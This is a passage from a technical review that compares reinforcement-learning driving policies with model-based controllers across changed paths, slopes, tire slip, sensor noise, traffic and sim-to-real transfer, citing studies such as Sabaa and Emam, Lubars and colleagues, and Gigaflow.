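The state feedback and Stanley controllers are weak benchmarks on the training curve. Their errors exceeded a meter, and state feedback left the corridor in five of the 30 starts and Stanley in four. The limit on the steering rate probably explains the poor results for state feedback. At the standard start, its lateral and heading terms produce a steering rate command of about 7 rad/s, 18 times the limit of 0.4 rad/s. Its gains come from a linear model that omits this limit, whereas the NMPC includes the limit in its planning and the policy was trained with it.

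### The policy's lead on the training curve

On the training curve, the policy's error was a third lower than the NMPC's. Ten policies trained from different random seeds had an average error of 0.336 m, with a standard deviation of 0.036 m, so the result was not due to one lucky training run. However, the policy's advantage depends on the NMPC's cost weights.

Under the default weights, steering at the maximum rate for one step is penalized as heavily as a lateral error of 1.6 m, so the NMPC steers gently even when this leaves sizable errors. With the most accurate weights that Sabaa and Emam found, the equivalent error was about 0.5 m, and the NMPC's RMSE was 0.309 m, slightly below the policy's. The policy's reward also penalizes lateral error but has no term for the steering rate. The two controllers therefore had different objectives, and the policy's lead over the default NMPC on this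 curve reflects tuning more than any limit of predictive control.

Sabaa and Emam did not repeat the other tests with the more accurate weights, so the remaining NMPC figures in the table may understate how closely an NMPC can follow a path.

Varying the start did not change the ranking. Over 30 starts up to 1.5 m to the side, at speeds of 2 to 6 m/s, the policy averaged 0.387 m and the NMPC 0.520 m, a highly significant difference in a paired statistical test. However, the NMPC again had its default weights, and the policy had trained on starts as far out as these. In a harder test, which did not include the NMPC, the car started up to 4.2 m to the side, and Sabaa and Emam added a filter that tested steering commands in a short simulation and replaced unsafe ones. Some runs still left the corridor, though a few of those starts may have been beyond recovery because the corridor ended only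 0.7 m farther out.

The policy also needed a preview of the road ahead. Without the preview, and with a reward that did not count recovered energy, its error was 0.459 m, about the same as the default NMPC's. Adding the preview reduced the error to 0.310 m.

### New paths

The NMPC was more accurate on every new path. The policy's error was 76% larger on the double lane change, 40% larger on the chicane (a quick series of alternating bends) and 57% larger on average on the random paths. The NMPC kept its default weights throughout, so its lead does not come from choosing weights after seeing the results. On the random paths, the gap of 0.093 m is more than twice either controller's standard deviation. Both controllers completed all 30 paths, but 30 runs provide little evidence about rare failures.

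These paths were new to the policy but gentler than the one it had trained on. The tightest bend on each random path had a radius between 12 and 48 m, compared with 9 m on the training curve, and the top speed was still 8 m/s. The test therefore measured interpolation in curvature and speed. The gentler bends also explain why both controllers had smaller errors on the new paths than on the training curve. A measure of degradation would count the easier task as an improvement in both controllers. Sabaa and Emam did not test the policy on a tighter bend or at a higher speed.

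The way its curvature input is scaled may have made the policy less accurate. The input is the local curvature divided by the largest curvature on the same path, so it is 1 at the sharpest point of every path. A path with a minimum radius of 48 m therefore gives the same input at that point as the 9 m bend did in training, although the gentle bend needs a steering angle of about 0.08 rad and the tight one 0.41 rad. The reference speed partly distinguishes them, since it is 8 m/s in the gentle bend and 4.8 m/s in the tight one. Dividing by a fixed curvature would remove the ambiguity, but Sabaa and Emam did not try this.

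Stanley also did well on the gentler paths and beat the policy on the lane change and the chicane. It averaged 0.304 m on the random paths, with a standard deviation of 0.426 m, but these figures include one failed run. If that run accounts for the whole spread, Stanley averaged about 0.23 m on the other 29 paths, slightly better than the policy. A fixed steering formula was probably enough on most of these paths.

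The PPO policy in *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, which adjusts pure pursuit, was trained on a small-scale version of the Hockenheim circuit. It then followed the reference line closely on the Montreal and Yas Marina layouts without further training.

### A slope missing from the model

Sabaa and Emam next added slopes of up to 3° to the training curve, making the road rise and fall, and left the controllers unchanged. Gravity speeds the car up or slows it down by up to 0.5 m/s², a fifth of the largest acceleration the controllers can command. The slope affects steering indirectly, because the car turns at a different rate when its speed differs from the plan.

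The NMPC's error rose from 0.474 to 0.524 m, while the policy's stayed almost the same, at 0.311 m. The policy reacts to the measured speed error at each step, whatever caused it. The NMPC also starts each plan from the measured speed, but it predicts the next five seconds as if the road were flat.

This effect is small and comes from one run per controller. When Sabaa and Emam compiled the same NMPC to run faster, solver tolerance alone changed its error on the flat curve by 0.021 m, while the slope added only 0.050 m. Neither controller had information about the slope, but state feedback became more accurate on it. A fairer test of predictive control would include an offset-free MPC, which could correct for the slope.

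### Tires that slip

For the next test, Sabaa and Emam replaced the plant with one in which the tires slip sideways and produce force in proportion to the slip. The NMPC kept its no-slip model. The policy's error rose by 0.159 m (51%) and the NMPC's by 0.086 m (18%), but the policy still had the lower error, 0.473 m against 0.560 m.

The change in vehicle dynamics was mild. Sabaa and Emam chose parameters that make the front and rear tires equally stiff and equally far from the car's center of mass. In a steady bend, such a car needs the same steering angle with slip as without it. Slip only delays the response, and at 8 m/s the turning rate gets 63% of the way to its new value in about 0.04 s, less than half of one control step. The simulated car also had plenty of grip, since the slip angle was capped at 0.12 rad, which still allows a sideways acceleration of 12.8 m/s², more than ordinary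 tires can supply on dry asphalt. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the controllers would perform on a slippery road.

The state feedback controller had a larger error without slip (1.155 m) than with it (0.740 m), although Sabaa and Emam designed it for a car without slip. Something other than the tires may have differed between the two tests, such as the starting speed.

Sabaa and Emam also added an LQR whose model included tire slip. Its error was 0.438 m, slightly below that of the unchanged policy. After 100,000 more training steps on the slip plant, the policy reached 0.273 m, the lowest error of all. This result concerns retraining, since the plant was no longer unfamiliar to the policy. They attribute the LQR's higher error to gains computed for 5 m/s, although they also describe those gains as scheduled by speed. They did not give the NMPC a model with slip, which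 would have been the equivalent adjustment.

At 8 m/s, the top speed on this plant, both controllers became unstable, with errors far above 5 m. Sabaa and Emam attribute this to sideways accelerations beyond the range in which tire force is proportional to slip. Taking the tightest bend of the training curve at 8 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², almost three times the cap they used when planning speeds.

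*A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) used the detailed vehicle simulator CarSim to compare an LQR, an MPC and a trained controller that includes a layer to correct unsafe commands. The tests used paths, speeds and levels of road grip that were absent from the trained controller's training. All three controllers completed every run.

### Noise in the measurements

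Sabaa and Emam also added random noise to the policy's observations. The policy's inputs are scaled, so a noise level of 0.05 corresponds to 25 cm of lateral position and 9° of heading. On the training curve, the policy's error was 0.308 m at a noise level of 0.01 and 0.369 m at 0.02, the highest level used in training. The error rose to 1.549 m at 0.05, about five times the error without noise, and to 2.015 m at 0.10.

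The steep rise starts somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, and the noise in real sensors may fall within that range. Sabaa and Emam cite lateral errors of 10 to 20 cm for satellite positioning in production cars, which corresponds to levels of 0.02 to 0.04. The heading noise was less realistic. At a level of 0.05, it was at least three times the error of 1° to 3° that they cite for automotive sensors.

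They ran this test only on the policy, so it does not show whether the NMPC would have done better. Model-based controllers can also be sensitive to noise, as Ali and colleagues showed in racing simulations with the simplest of their three vehicle models.

### False, late and missing laser scans

In *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) compared a learned and a model-based controller when their sensors were impaired. The controllers had to overtake a slower car in a simulator for one-tenth-scale racing, using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Both ran at 30 Hz in ROS2, a common software framework for robots.

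The learned controller combined two simple ones. Pure pursuit followed the racing line, and a gap follower steered toward open space in the laser scan. A PPO policy chose a weight between 0 and 1 for blending their commands. The policy acted only when another car blocked the way. A separate rule stopped the car if an obstacle came too close or the data became too old.

The model-based controller was a simplified MPC. At each step it used a bicycle model to predict where each of 9 or 17 fixed steering angles would take the car over the next 0.8 s. It rejected or heavily penalized any path that came too close to an obstacle in the scan, then applied the first command of the best remaining path.

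The learned controller succeeded in all ten runs with clean scans on a track it had not been trained on. The predictive controller succeeded in nine and ran out of time in the other. A difference of one run in ten is not evidence that either controller is better.

The researchers then delayed every scan by 200 ms, which is six control steps, replaced 30% of the scans with the previous scan, and added 5 cm of random noise to the distances. In 0%, 20% or 40% of the scans, they also gave 12% of the forward beams a false reading of 10 cm. They ran each setting 30 times. As false readings became more common, the learned controller's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the predictive controller's. The predictive controller mostly failed by running out of time or coming too close to an obstacle.

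Elgouhary and El-Wakeel attribute the difference to how the controllers use the scan. The predictive controller checks each candidate path against it, so a few false readings can make the road ahead look blocked, and a delayed or repeated scan prolongs the mistake. The learned policy receives a summary of the space ahead, such as the minimum distance or a low percentile, and its output changes gradually. But the summary alone may not explain the result. If 12% of the beams it covers read 10 cm, the minimum and any percentile below the twelfth will be 10 cm too. The gradual output could matter more, but the study did not test the parts of the learned controller separately.

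The comparison therefore does not show that learning caused the difference in results. Filtering the scans over time might have helped the predictive controller just as much. The two controllers may also have received different inputs. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel describe the inputs as identical, but their list of data channels includes the other car's position only for the learned controller. They also describe a version of the policy that uses only LiDAR to detect the other car.

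### A demonstrator away from its tuned speed

*Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* compares a model-based controller with a DDPG policy that learned partly from its demonstrations. The controller added a PID correction to the steering command of an MPC with a fixed linear model. During training in the CARLA simulator, the car followed the controller's command instead of the policy's with a set probability, and the reward penalized differences between the two commands. But the reward also depended on speed along the path and lateral error, so the policy could improve on the controller.

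Outside the track and speed it was tuned for, the demonstrator could not keep the car within 1.5 m of the lane center. The policy kept the car in the lane on a circle of 50 m radius at every throttle setting tested, and its average lateral error rose from 3 mm at a setting of 0.4 to 10 cm at full throttle. It also completed an unfamiliar track shaped like the Monza racing circuit, and followed the track's path when the researchers added random errors to the points that define it.

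The policy trained with a speed profile from a European driving cycle, which covers a wide range of speeds, but the researchers tuned the demonstrator for only one speed. The study did not include a demonstrator whose model or gains changed with speed.

Speed was probably a bigger problem for the demonstrator than the new path was. The paper gives the demonstrator's total computing time for a lap of the Monza-shaped track at a throttle setting of 0.4, which suggests that it could complete the track at a suitable speed. The researchers published no lateral errors for the demonstrator, so the size of the policy's advantage is unknown.

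### Earlier comparisons

Both kinds of controller showed the same dependence on speed in an earlier study, *Comparing Model-based and Data-driven controllers for an autonomous vehicle task* (López Pulgarín, Irmak and colleagues, 2018). A human drove a simulated car out of its lane at 60 or 110 km/h, then either an MPC or a DDPG policy with an added proportional-integral loop took over. Both brought the car back. The policy's steering oscillated more, especially at 60 km/h, which the researchers link to its training at higher speeds. At 110 km/h, the MPC, whose steering model was linearized at 36 km/h, returned the car to the lane so sharply that the researchers warn it could spin.

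Each controller therefore did worse at speeds farther from those used to prepare it. The evidence is limited to one example of each takeover. Both controllers were also unstable at first when they took over from the human, and the researchers had to phase in the new commands gradually. The policy used 29 sensor inputs, including 19 distance readings that the MPC did not use, and only two of three training runs produced a good policy.

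A 2019 simulation study compared an LQR with a learned DDPG policy for reversing a tractor-trailer to a loading dock, varying the trailer's wheelbase, the hitch length and the speed. The LQR tended to be slightly more precise in runs where it did not jackknife (fold the trailer against the tractor). But the policy succeeded on paths where the LQR jackknifed, and it never jackknifed, even with trailers absent from its training. The LQR's gains relied on an accurate model of the trailer, and LQR cannot enforce a limit on the angle between trailer and tractor. An MPC could include such a limit, so the result does not extend to model-based control in general.

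In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles*, Cornet (2020) studied steering near the friction limit in simulation. One policy used the RL algorithm SAC and was free to let the car slide. Another used LSAC, which adds a safety constraint to SAC. Cornet compared them with an MPC that had the simulator's own tire model, so there was little model mismatch. The MPC and the LSAC policy were both constrained to keep the car's sideways velocity and turning rate within stable limits.

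In lane changes at 50 and 75 km/h, the three controllers performed about equally well. Cornet then simulated another car striking the rear axle from the side, which was not part of the training. The SAC policy recovered from the two weaker impacts but spun after the two stronger ones. After the stronger impacts, the MPC slid off the road before eventually returning to its path. The LSAC policy began to countersteer sooner and stayed closest to the path.

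On a race track, the stability constraint became a disadvantage. The policies were trained at speeds that used 70 to 85% of the available friction, and Cornet tested them at up to 90%. At the higher speeds, the MPC and the LSAC policy ran wide and left the road to avoid sliding, while the SAC policy drifted through the bends and followed the path most closely. Cornet then trained a new LSAC policy with the edge of the road as its constraint and a penalty for instability. This policy usually kept the car stable and let it slide only when it was about to leave the road. The MPC also had a limit at the edge of the road but reacted too late. Cornet thinks different tuning or a different prediction model might correct this.

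The results thus depended at least as much on what each controller had to avoid as on whether it was learned. Cornet left changes in road friction and sensor noise to later work.

### Which changes favored which controller

The NMPC did better than the policy on new paths whose bends and speeds stayed within the range of the policy's training. The NMPC's equations hold on any such path, while the policy has to generalize from one curve. The policy did better with tire slip and on the unmodeled slope, but its advantage was less clear. Most of its lead on the slope was already present on the flat curve, where different weights eliminated it. Its lead shrank when tire slip was added.

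Changes in speed harmed whichever controller had been trained or tuned more narrowly, as in the tests of the MPC-PID demonstrator and of both controllers by López Pulgarín and colleagues. The DDPG policy handled a different trailer better than an LQR with no limit on jackknifing, and the learned blend handled false laser readings better than a simple predictive controller without a filter. In both cases, a better model-based design might have narrowed the gap.

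Sabaa and Emam report results with noise in position and heading only for the policy. The effect of lost grip is also largely unknown, because their vehicle model with slip had more grip than a real road and Cornet did not vary friction.

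## Changed traffic: a merging experiment and large-scale self-play

Other road users can change while the road, the car and its sensors stay the same. Tests of such changes mostly concern speed control and planning, such as when to enter a gap, so they show little about how accurately a controller steers. In a merging experiment from 2020, learned policies often crashed in traffic they had not trained on, while a predictive planner never crashed. More recent policies, trained on far more varied traffic, have outscored rule-based planners on unfamiliar roads and among unfamiliar drivers.

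### A merge onto a simulated highway

Lubars and colleagues simulated a car that starts on a ramp about 160 m before the merge point, at a random speed between 5 and 25 m/s. The road determines the car's path, so the controller only sets acceleration and braking. The cars on the highway hold a set speed unless they must brake to avoid a collision.

The model-based controller was a predictive speed planner. It predicted where the other cars would be over the next five seconds and marked those positions on a grid of time and distance along the merging car's path. It then searched the grid for the collision-free route with the lowest total penalty for closeness to other cars, deviation from a target speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The predictions did not depend on the plan, so the planner could not account for another driver braking to let the car in.

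The learned controller was a DDPG policy that chose the jerk. Its inputs were the motion of its own car, the two nearest cars ahead and the two nearest behind. The reward was +10 for a successful merge and -10 for a crash, with a penalty of 0.02 for each 0.2 s step and another for jerk. Merging five seconds sooner therefore avoided 0.5 points of penalty, which, ignoring discounting, was enough to offset a 2.5 percentage point increase in crash risk.

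The researchers trained separate policies on five kinds of traffic and ran each controller for 4,000 episodes per condition. The free gap in the table is the distance between one car's rear bumper and the next car's front bumper. The last column gives the crash rate of the policy trained on that row's traffic.

| Traffic | Speed (m/s) | Time between cars (s) | Free gap (m) | Policy's crash rate |
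|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 7 | 1.2–2.0 | 3.4–9.0 | 0.225% |
| Medium | 7 | 1.8–2.6 | 7.6–13.2 | 0.8% |
| Low | 7 | 2.4–3.2 | 11.8–17.4 | 0.325% |
| Moderate | 11 | 1.2–2.0 | 8.2–17.0 | 0.55% |
| Fast | 15 | 1.2–2.0 | 13.0–25.0 | 0.225% |

The planner had no crashes in any of the five. The policies merged 0.8 to 6.5 seconds sooner on average, with a quarter to just over a third of the planner's jerk. They saved the least time in fast traffic, where the gaps are widest. In heavy traffic, more than a quarter of the gaps are shorter than the 5 m merging car, so a quick merge usually requires another driver to brake. A policy can learn from experience that drivers will brake. None of the hundreds of planner settings tried in heavy traffic matched the policies in both speed and smoothness.

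### The same policies in unfamiliar traffic

Lubars and colleagues then tested the medium-traffic and moderate-traffic policies in traffic that was not used to train them. The last column gives results for a combination of policy and planner, described below.

| Trained on | Tested on | Policy's crash rate | Planner's crash rate | Combination's crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Low | 1.025% | 0% | 0.05% |
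| Medium | Heavy | 21.2% | 0% | 0.175% |
| Moderate | Fast | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | Heavy | 85.1% | 0% | 0% |

A policy trained on heavy traffic could manage it, with a crash rate of 0.225%. Two policies trained on other traffic had crash rates of 21.2% and 85.1% in heavy traffic. In their training, the highway cars started at least 7.6 m apart, so neither had practiced with gaps that were too short from the start.

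Short gaps cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the change from moderate to fast traffic caused many crashes even though it widened the gaps. In fast traffic, the policy trained on moderate traffic crashed in 18.8% of episodes, compared with 0.225% for the policy trained on fast traffic.

### How fair the comparison was

The researchers trained each policy on a single traffic pattern, so these results show what can happen after narrow training. They trained three policies per pattern and reported only the one that did best on that pattern. The other two might have done better or worse in unfamiliar traffic.

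The planner had an advantage in two of the four tests. The researchers chose its settings with a grid search, which they describe only for heavy traffic, and they discarded settings unless the planner merged successfully in every episode. If the search used heavy traffic, only settings with a perfect record there could be selected. The planner's results in the other kinds of traffic are better evidence, because it kept the same settings throughout. But that traffic all has wider gaps than heavy traffic, so the planner was never tested in harder traffic than it was apparently tuned on. It would be fairer to tune the planner on medium traffic and then test it in heavy traffic, as the researchers did with the policy.

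The planner's prediction errors were probably also in the safe direction. Its predictions did not account for other drivers braking for the merging car, so when they braked, the gap was wider than predicted. A driver who sped up to close the gap would make it narrower than predicted.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) simulated a T-junction where half of the drivers would yield to the merging car and half would ignore it. The only advance clue was that the aggressive drivers tended to follow the car in front slightly more closely. Adding a second network that estimated each driver's type from recent motion raised a PPO policy's success rate by 70% with one network design and by 140% with another. The policy had encountered both types of driver in training, but it could not observe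 their intentions directly, just as a policy often cannot observe road friction.

### Combining the policy with the planner

Lubars and colleagues also built a controller that uses the policy by default and hands over to the planner when the policy's commands look unsafe. At each step, it does the following:

1. It simulates the next few steps with the policy in control, using the planner's model to predict the other cars.
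2. If the merging car would come within 5.1 m of another car's position, the planner takes over. The cars are 5 m long, so this threshold leaves 10 cm between bumpers.
3. It runs the planner from the last simulated state. If the planner cannot find a safe way to continue from there, the planner takes over immediately.
4. If the policy would leave the car standing still, or if the planner's route is both smoother and gets farther, the planner takes over. Otherwise, the car follows the policy's command.

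The third step matters because a car can keep its distance for a few steps and still end up where a crash is unavoidable.

The combination did not crash in any of the five kinds of traffic when its policy had trained on them. In unfamiliar traffic, it crashed in at most seven of 4,000 episodes. Even with the policy that crashed in 85.1% of episodes on its own, it did not crash and merged 5.4 seconds sooner than the planner. However, its ride in that test was slightly less smooth than the planner's, and in fast traffic it took one second longer to merge.

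These checks should prevent every crash if the predictions are perfect. The predictions are imperfect, so a few crashes remained. A larger minimum distance would make the planner take over sooner, but the drive would be somewhat slower and less comfortable. The combination also depends on the assumptions about other drivers built into the planner, and the researchers did not test it among drivers who refuse to yield.

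### Training on traffic that the policy creates

A designer can also make the training traffic much more varied. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow. In self-play, the policy under training controls every road user in the simulation and learns from all their experience, so the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy.

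Gigaflow gives each of these drivers a random destination, vehicle size and set of reward weights, because self-play would produce another narrow traffic pattern if they all behaved alike. For example, the penalty weight for crossing a stop line illegally ranges from 0 to 1, so some drivers obey traffic lights and others tend to run them. A few drive against the traffic. The policy observes the weights of the vehicle it controls, but not other drivers' weights or destinations.

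The roads came from eight synthetic maps with 136 km of drivable lanes, which the simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. Gigaflow also added random noise to the vehicles' measured states and to their motion. It ran 38,400 copies of this world at once, each with up to 150 road users.

The researchers trained the policy with PPO and a discount factor of 0.999. With steps of 0.3 s, the effective horizon is about five minutes, compared with five seconds for the merging planner. The training procedure discarded about 80% of the experience because most of it was routine driving from which the policy had little left to learn. Training covered 1.6 billion km without any recordings of human drivers and took less than ten days on eight graphics processors.

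### Rule-based planners on the same benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy zero-shot on three benchmarks, including nuPlan, the 100-point benchmark that Canevaro and colleagues used. Val14 is a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, each lasting 15 seconds. Planners earn points for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying certain rules and driving comfortably.

The simplest rule-based planner follows the center of its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM),

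dv/dt = a(1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, a its acceleration limit, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* a safety margin. On an empty road, a car at half its desired speed accelerates at 94% of the limit. If the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the car roughly holds its speed. At half the margin, it brakes at three times the acceleration limit.

This formula was hard to beat for some time. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), IDM scored 76 to 77 on nuPlan, more than the best purely learned planner in the comparison. PDM-Closed, another rule-based planner, scored 92 to 93. It uses IDM to generate several speed profiles along the lane, simulates them a short way ahead and picks the best.

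Learned planners have since overtaken both. The table gives Val14 scores with replayed and with reactive traffic. In the reactive version, IDM controls the other cars, while pedestrians still follow the recording.

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 75.60 | 77.33 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| Gigaflow | RL with self-play | not reported | 93.80 |
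| DriveRL | RL on recorded scenes | 95.16 | 94.25 |

Gigaflow's lead of 1.7 points over PDM-Closed is small, but its policy had never trained on nuPlan's roads or with nuPlan's traffic model. The nuPlan scenes include left-hand traffic from Singapore.

The other two benchmarks gave similar results. On CARLA routes of 1 to 3 km, which take several minutes to drive, the policy scored 93 and the best hand-designed driver scored 90. Both had exact information about the road and the other traffic. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided five. They attribute most of the others to simulated cars that swerved into the tested car or to scenes that began with a collision. They were judging their own policy, but they published videos of the collisions.

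### DriveZero and OpenGigaflow

DriveRL, in the last row of the table, comes from Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026). It learned to drive by reinforcement learning without imitating human drivers. Its result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar traffic because it was trained with the same two kinds of traffic used in the test. Its training scenes came from nuPlan recordings, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM traffic. By default, the policy controlled only one car per scene. The Xiaomi team also tried self-play and found little benefit on nuPlan. They suggest that more natural interaction does not improve scores on a benchmark with IDM traffic.

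Adding a search during driving raised DriveRL's average score across six nuPlan tests slightly, from 93.01 to 93.57. The search simulates up to 64 possible first commands over the next second, with the policy choosing all later commands. It scores each outcome using the training reward and the policy's learned estimate of future reward. The car follows the policy's usual command unless another scores better by a set margin. Like the combination in the merging experiment, the search simulates a policy's commands before the car follows them, but all the alternatives come from the policy itself.

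DriveRL also outscored a replay of the human driver's recorded path, which earned 93.53 with replayed traffic and 80.32 with reactive traffic. The comparison with reactive traffic is unfair to the human driver, because the simulated cars behave differently from the ones the driver responded to and the replayed path cannot adjust.

In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released the self-play approach as open-source software. They trained policies only on synthetic traffic in CARLA maps, and these policies matched the benchmark performance of Gigaflow and DriveZero without further training. The software runs the original training recipe on one graphics processor instead of eight.

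These results are not easy to reproduce, however. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play on a map of a real city, but the policies scored below Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. They traced the difference to specific faults. Some policies exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave them no incentive to stop at stop signs. More varied traffic would not correct such faults.

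### How much the breadth of training matters

The contrast between the merging policies and Gigaflow fits the explanation that learned controllers fail from lack of exposure, but the two studies also differ in their algorithm, task and amount of training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests the explanation more directly by varying the number of maps used for self-play. The table gives scores out of 1 in IDM traffic for policies trained without human data.

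| Training maps | Score | Episodes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.296 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 0.577 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.842 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.876 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.893 | 3.8% |

The same method thus produced one policy that caused a collision in almost half of its episodes and another that did so in fewer than one in 25. Most of the improvement came by 1,000 maps, and at-fault collisions did not fall further between 10,000 and 50,000 maps.

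With only 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving demonstrations also cut the at-fault collision rate, from 28.9% to 16.8%. Three hours of demonstrations lowered it less, to 21.8%. Going from 100 to 1,000 maps without demonstrations reduced collisions more than either amount of demonstrations did.

Rule-based planners do not train on traffic, but their rules can also fit ordinary traffic better than unusual traffic. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners on interPlan, a set of rarer situations such as jaywalking pedestrians and parked cars that block the lane. PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but only 42 on interPlan, still the best interPlan result in the study. It passed the parked car in only one of ten overtaking scenes, the one without oncoming traffic. It did worse than plain IDM in scenes with jaywalkers, possibly because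 it compares speed profiles only two seconds ahead.

This 50-point drop shows that the planner's perfect record in the merging experiment does not extend to hand-designed planning in general. *TerraZero* (2026), from the company Applied Intuition, describes a learned policy that has since achieved the top score on both Val14 and interPlan. The policy was trained entirely by self-play in procedurally generated traffic, and it does not switch to a rule-based planner in difficult situations.

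### What the benchmarks leave untested

The simulated drivers are much less varied than real ones. IDM cars keep their distance by a formula and replayed cars cannot react at all, so tests with them cannot show whether a policy's driving confuses people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans, since a maneuver that works well among copies of the same policy can still surprise a human driver.

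Gigaflow's most striking safety figure cannot be compared with a crash rate among human drivers. Its policy averaged about 3 million km between incidents in simulation, while human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the same policy controlled every vehicle in the test, with reward weights that made them all cautious, and the researchers had removed the random noise from the vehicles' motion. The figure shows that the policy drives very reliably among careful copies of itself.

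According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations, while CARLA's penalizes them almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. A high nuPlan score therefore does not show that a policy stops at red lights.

Most of these policies receive a list of nearby vehicles and a map instead of camera images. The nuPlan and Waymax tests include some errors from real perception systems, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear late. To remove the need for a vehicle list, the Xiaomi team trained a camera-based planner to reproduce DriveRL's paths. The planner scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, slightly above the human driver's 94.8. But NAVSIM simulates each planned path for only a few seconds, without replanning, as KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

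The camera-based planner averaged 46.6 in HUGSIM, where it has to respond to the results of its own driving. It scored 81.9 on the easy scenes and 24.7 on the hard ones. HUGSIM's scenes and scoring differ from NAVSIM's, so the gap between the planner's scores on the two benchmarks does not measure the effect of closed-loop testing alone. The HUGSIM result was the best among the methods compared in *DriveZero*, none of which had trained for that benchmark.

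*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play to camera-based policies. In one example that began near the edge of the road, a policy trained by self-play slowed down and steered back into its lane, while the same network trained by imitation drifted off the road. This single example is consistent with the earlier finding that imitation provides few examples of recovery.

None of the benchmark comparisons above varied road friction or the car's mass. Gigaflow's random vehicle sizes and motion noise may help its policy drive a somewhat different car, but its benchmark scores do not show whether the policy would slow down enough for an icy bend. The Xiaomi team has run a version of DriveRL trained with self-play and extensive domain randomization on a small fleet, and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. They did not publish how often the cars crashed or needed a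 human to take over.

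## From simulation to real vehicles

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real vehicle causes a distribution shift in both the dynamics and the observations, even on a familiar road. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, list tire temperature, tire pressure, road surface and load among the factors that alter a car's response, and consider it infeasible to model them all accurately. The steering motor adds lag, and the sensors and computer add delay. The car must also estimate its position and speed, which a simulator supplies exactly.

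A model-based controller also faces changed conditions when it moves from simulation to a real vehicle, because its model leaves things out too. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) describes a model predictive controller that lapped the Yas Marina circuit in a full-size race car in 58.76 s, about 2% slower than a former Formula 1 driver in the same car. The car strayed up to 40 cm from its planned line. The paper attributes this to a bump in the middle of a bend, which changed the load on the tires and therefore their sideways force. The controller's model did not include the road's three-dimensional shape.

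Computing time can also make a controller perform differently on a real vehicle than in simulation. In *TADPO* (2026), a paper on off-road driving, several predictive controllers did much worse in simulation when they had to compute their commands in real time. The paper's learned policy drove a real vehicle along an 800 m course at 3.4 m/s, with a mean lateral error of 0.45 m. On a shorter course with randomly placed barrels, it covered an average of 71% of the distance over 12 runs.

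### A policy and an MPC on one race car

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, used the same vehicle model and the same one-eighth-scale race car for a PPO policy and an MPC. They recorded an expert driving the car for 36 minutes on several tracks, covering a wide range of tire slip, and fitted a bicycle model with realistic tire behavior to the recordings. They minimized the prediction error over sequences of 85 samples (0.85 s) so that the fit would account for small errors that build up over time.

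The model also includes the lag of the steering motor,

dδ/dt = (δ_ref − δ)/T

where δ_ref is the commanded steering angle, δ the actual one and T the time constant. The wheel speed follows an equation of the same form.

The policy trained in this simulator for 120 million steps of 0.05 s, or 69 days of driving. Its reward was the distance gained along the center line, with a penalty for leaving the track. Its inputs were the car's motion and position, the commanded and actual steering angles and wheel speeds, and the curvature and width of the track ahead.

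The MPC also maximized progress along the center line, with a penalty for leaving the track. The researchers added penalties for abrupt commands and sliding, partly to help the solver finish in time, and tuned the weights of these added penalties. The MPC planned 2.67 s ahead, less than half a lap, whereas the policy's discount factor of 0.99 gave it an effective horizon of five seconds. To allow for its computing time, the MPC started each plan from a predicted state instead of the latest measured one.

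Each controller drove 20 laps of an L-shaped track 17 m long and 1 m wide. So did a human who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. The table's off-track error is the distance beyond the track's edge, summed over time and averaged per lap. The policy's value is equivalent to being 2 cm outside the track for about a tenth of a second per lap.

| Driver | Fastest lap (s) | Mean lap (s) | Off-track error (m·s) |
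|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | 5.561 | 5.768 | 0.00216 |
| MPC | 5.639 | 5.804 | 0.00083 |
| Human | 5.847 | 5.939 | 0.01970 |
| PPO, trained without actuator lag | 6.430 | 6.785 | 0.00118 |
| PPO, given its position along the track instead of the track's shape | 5.598 | 5.812 | 0.00178 |

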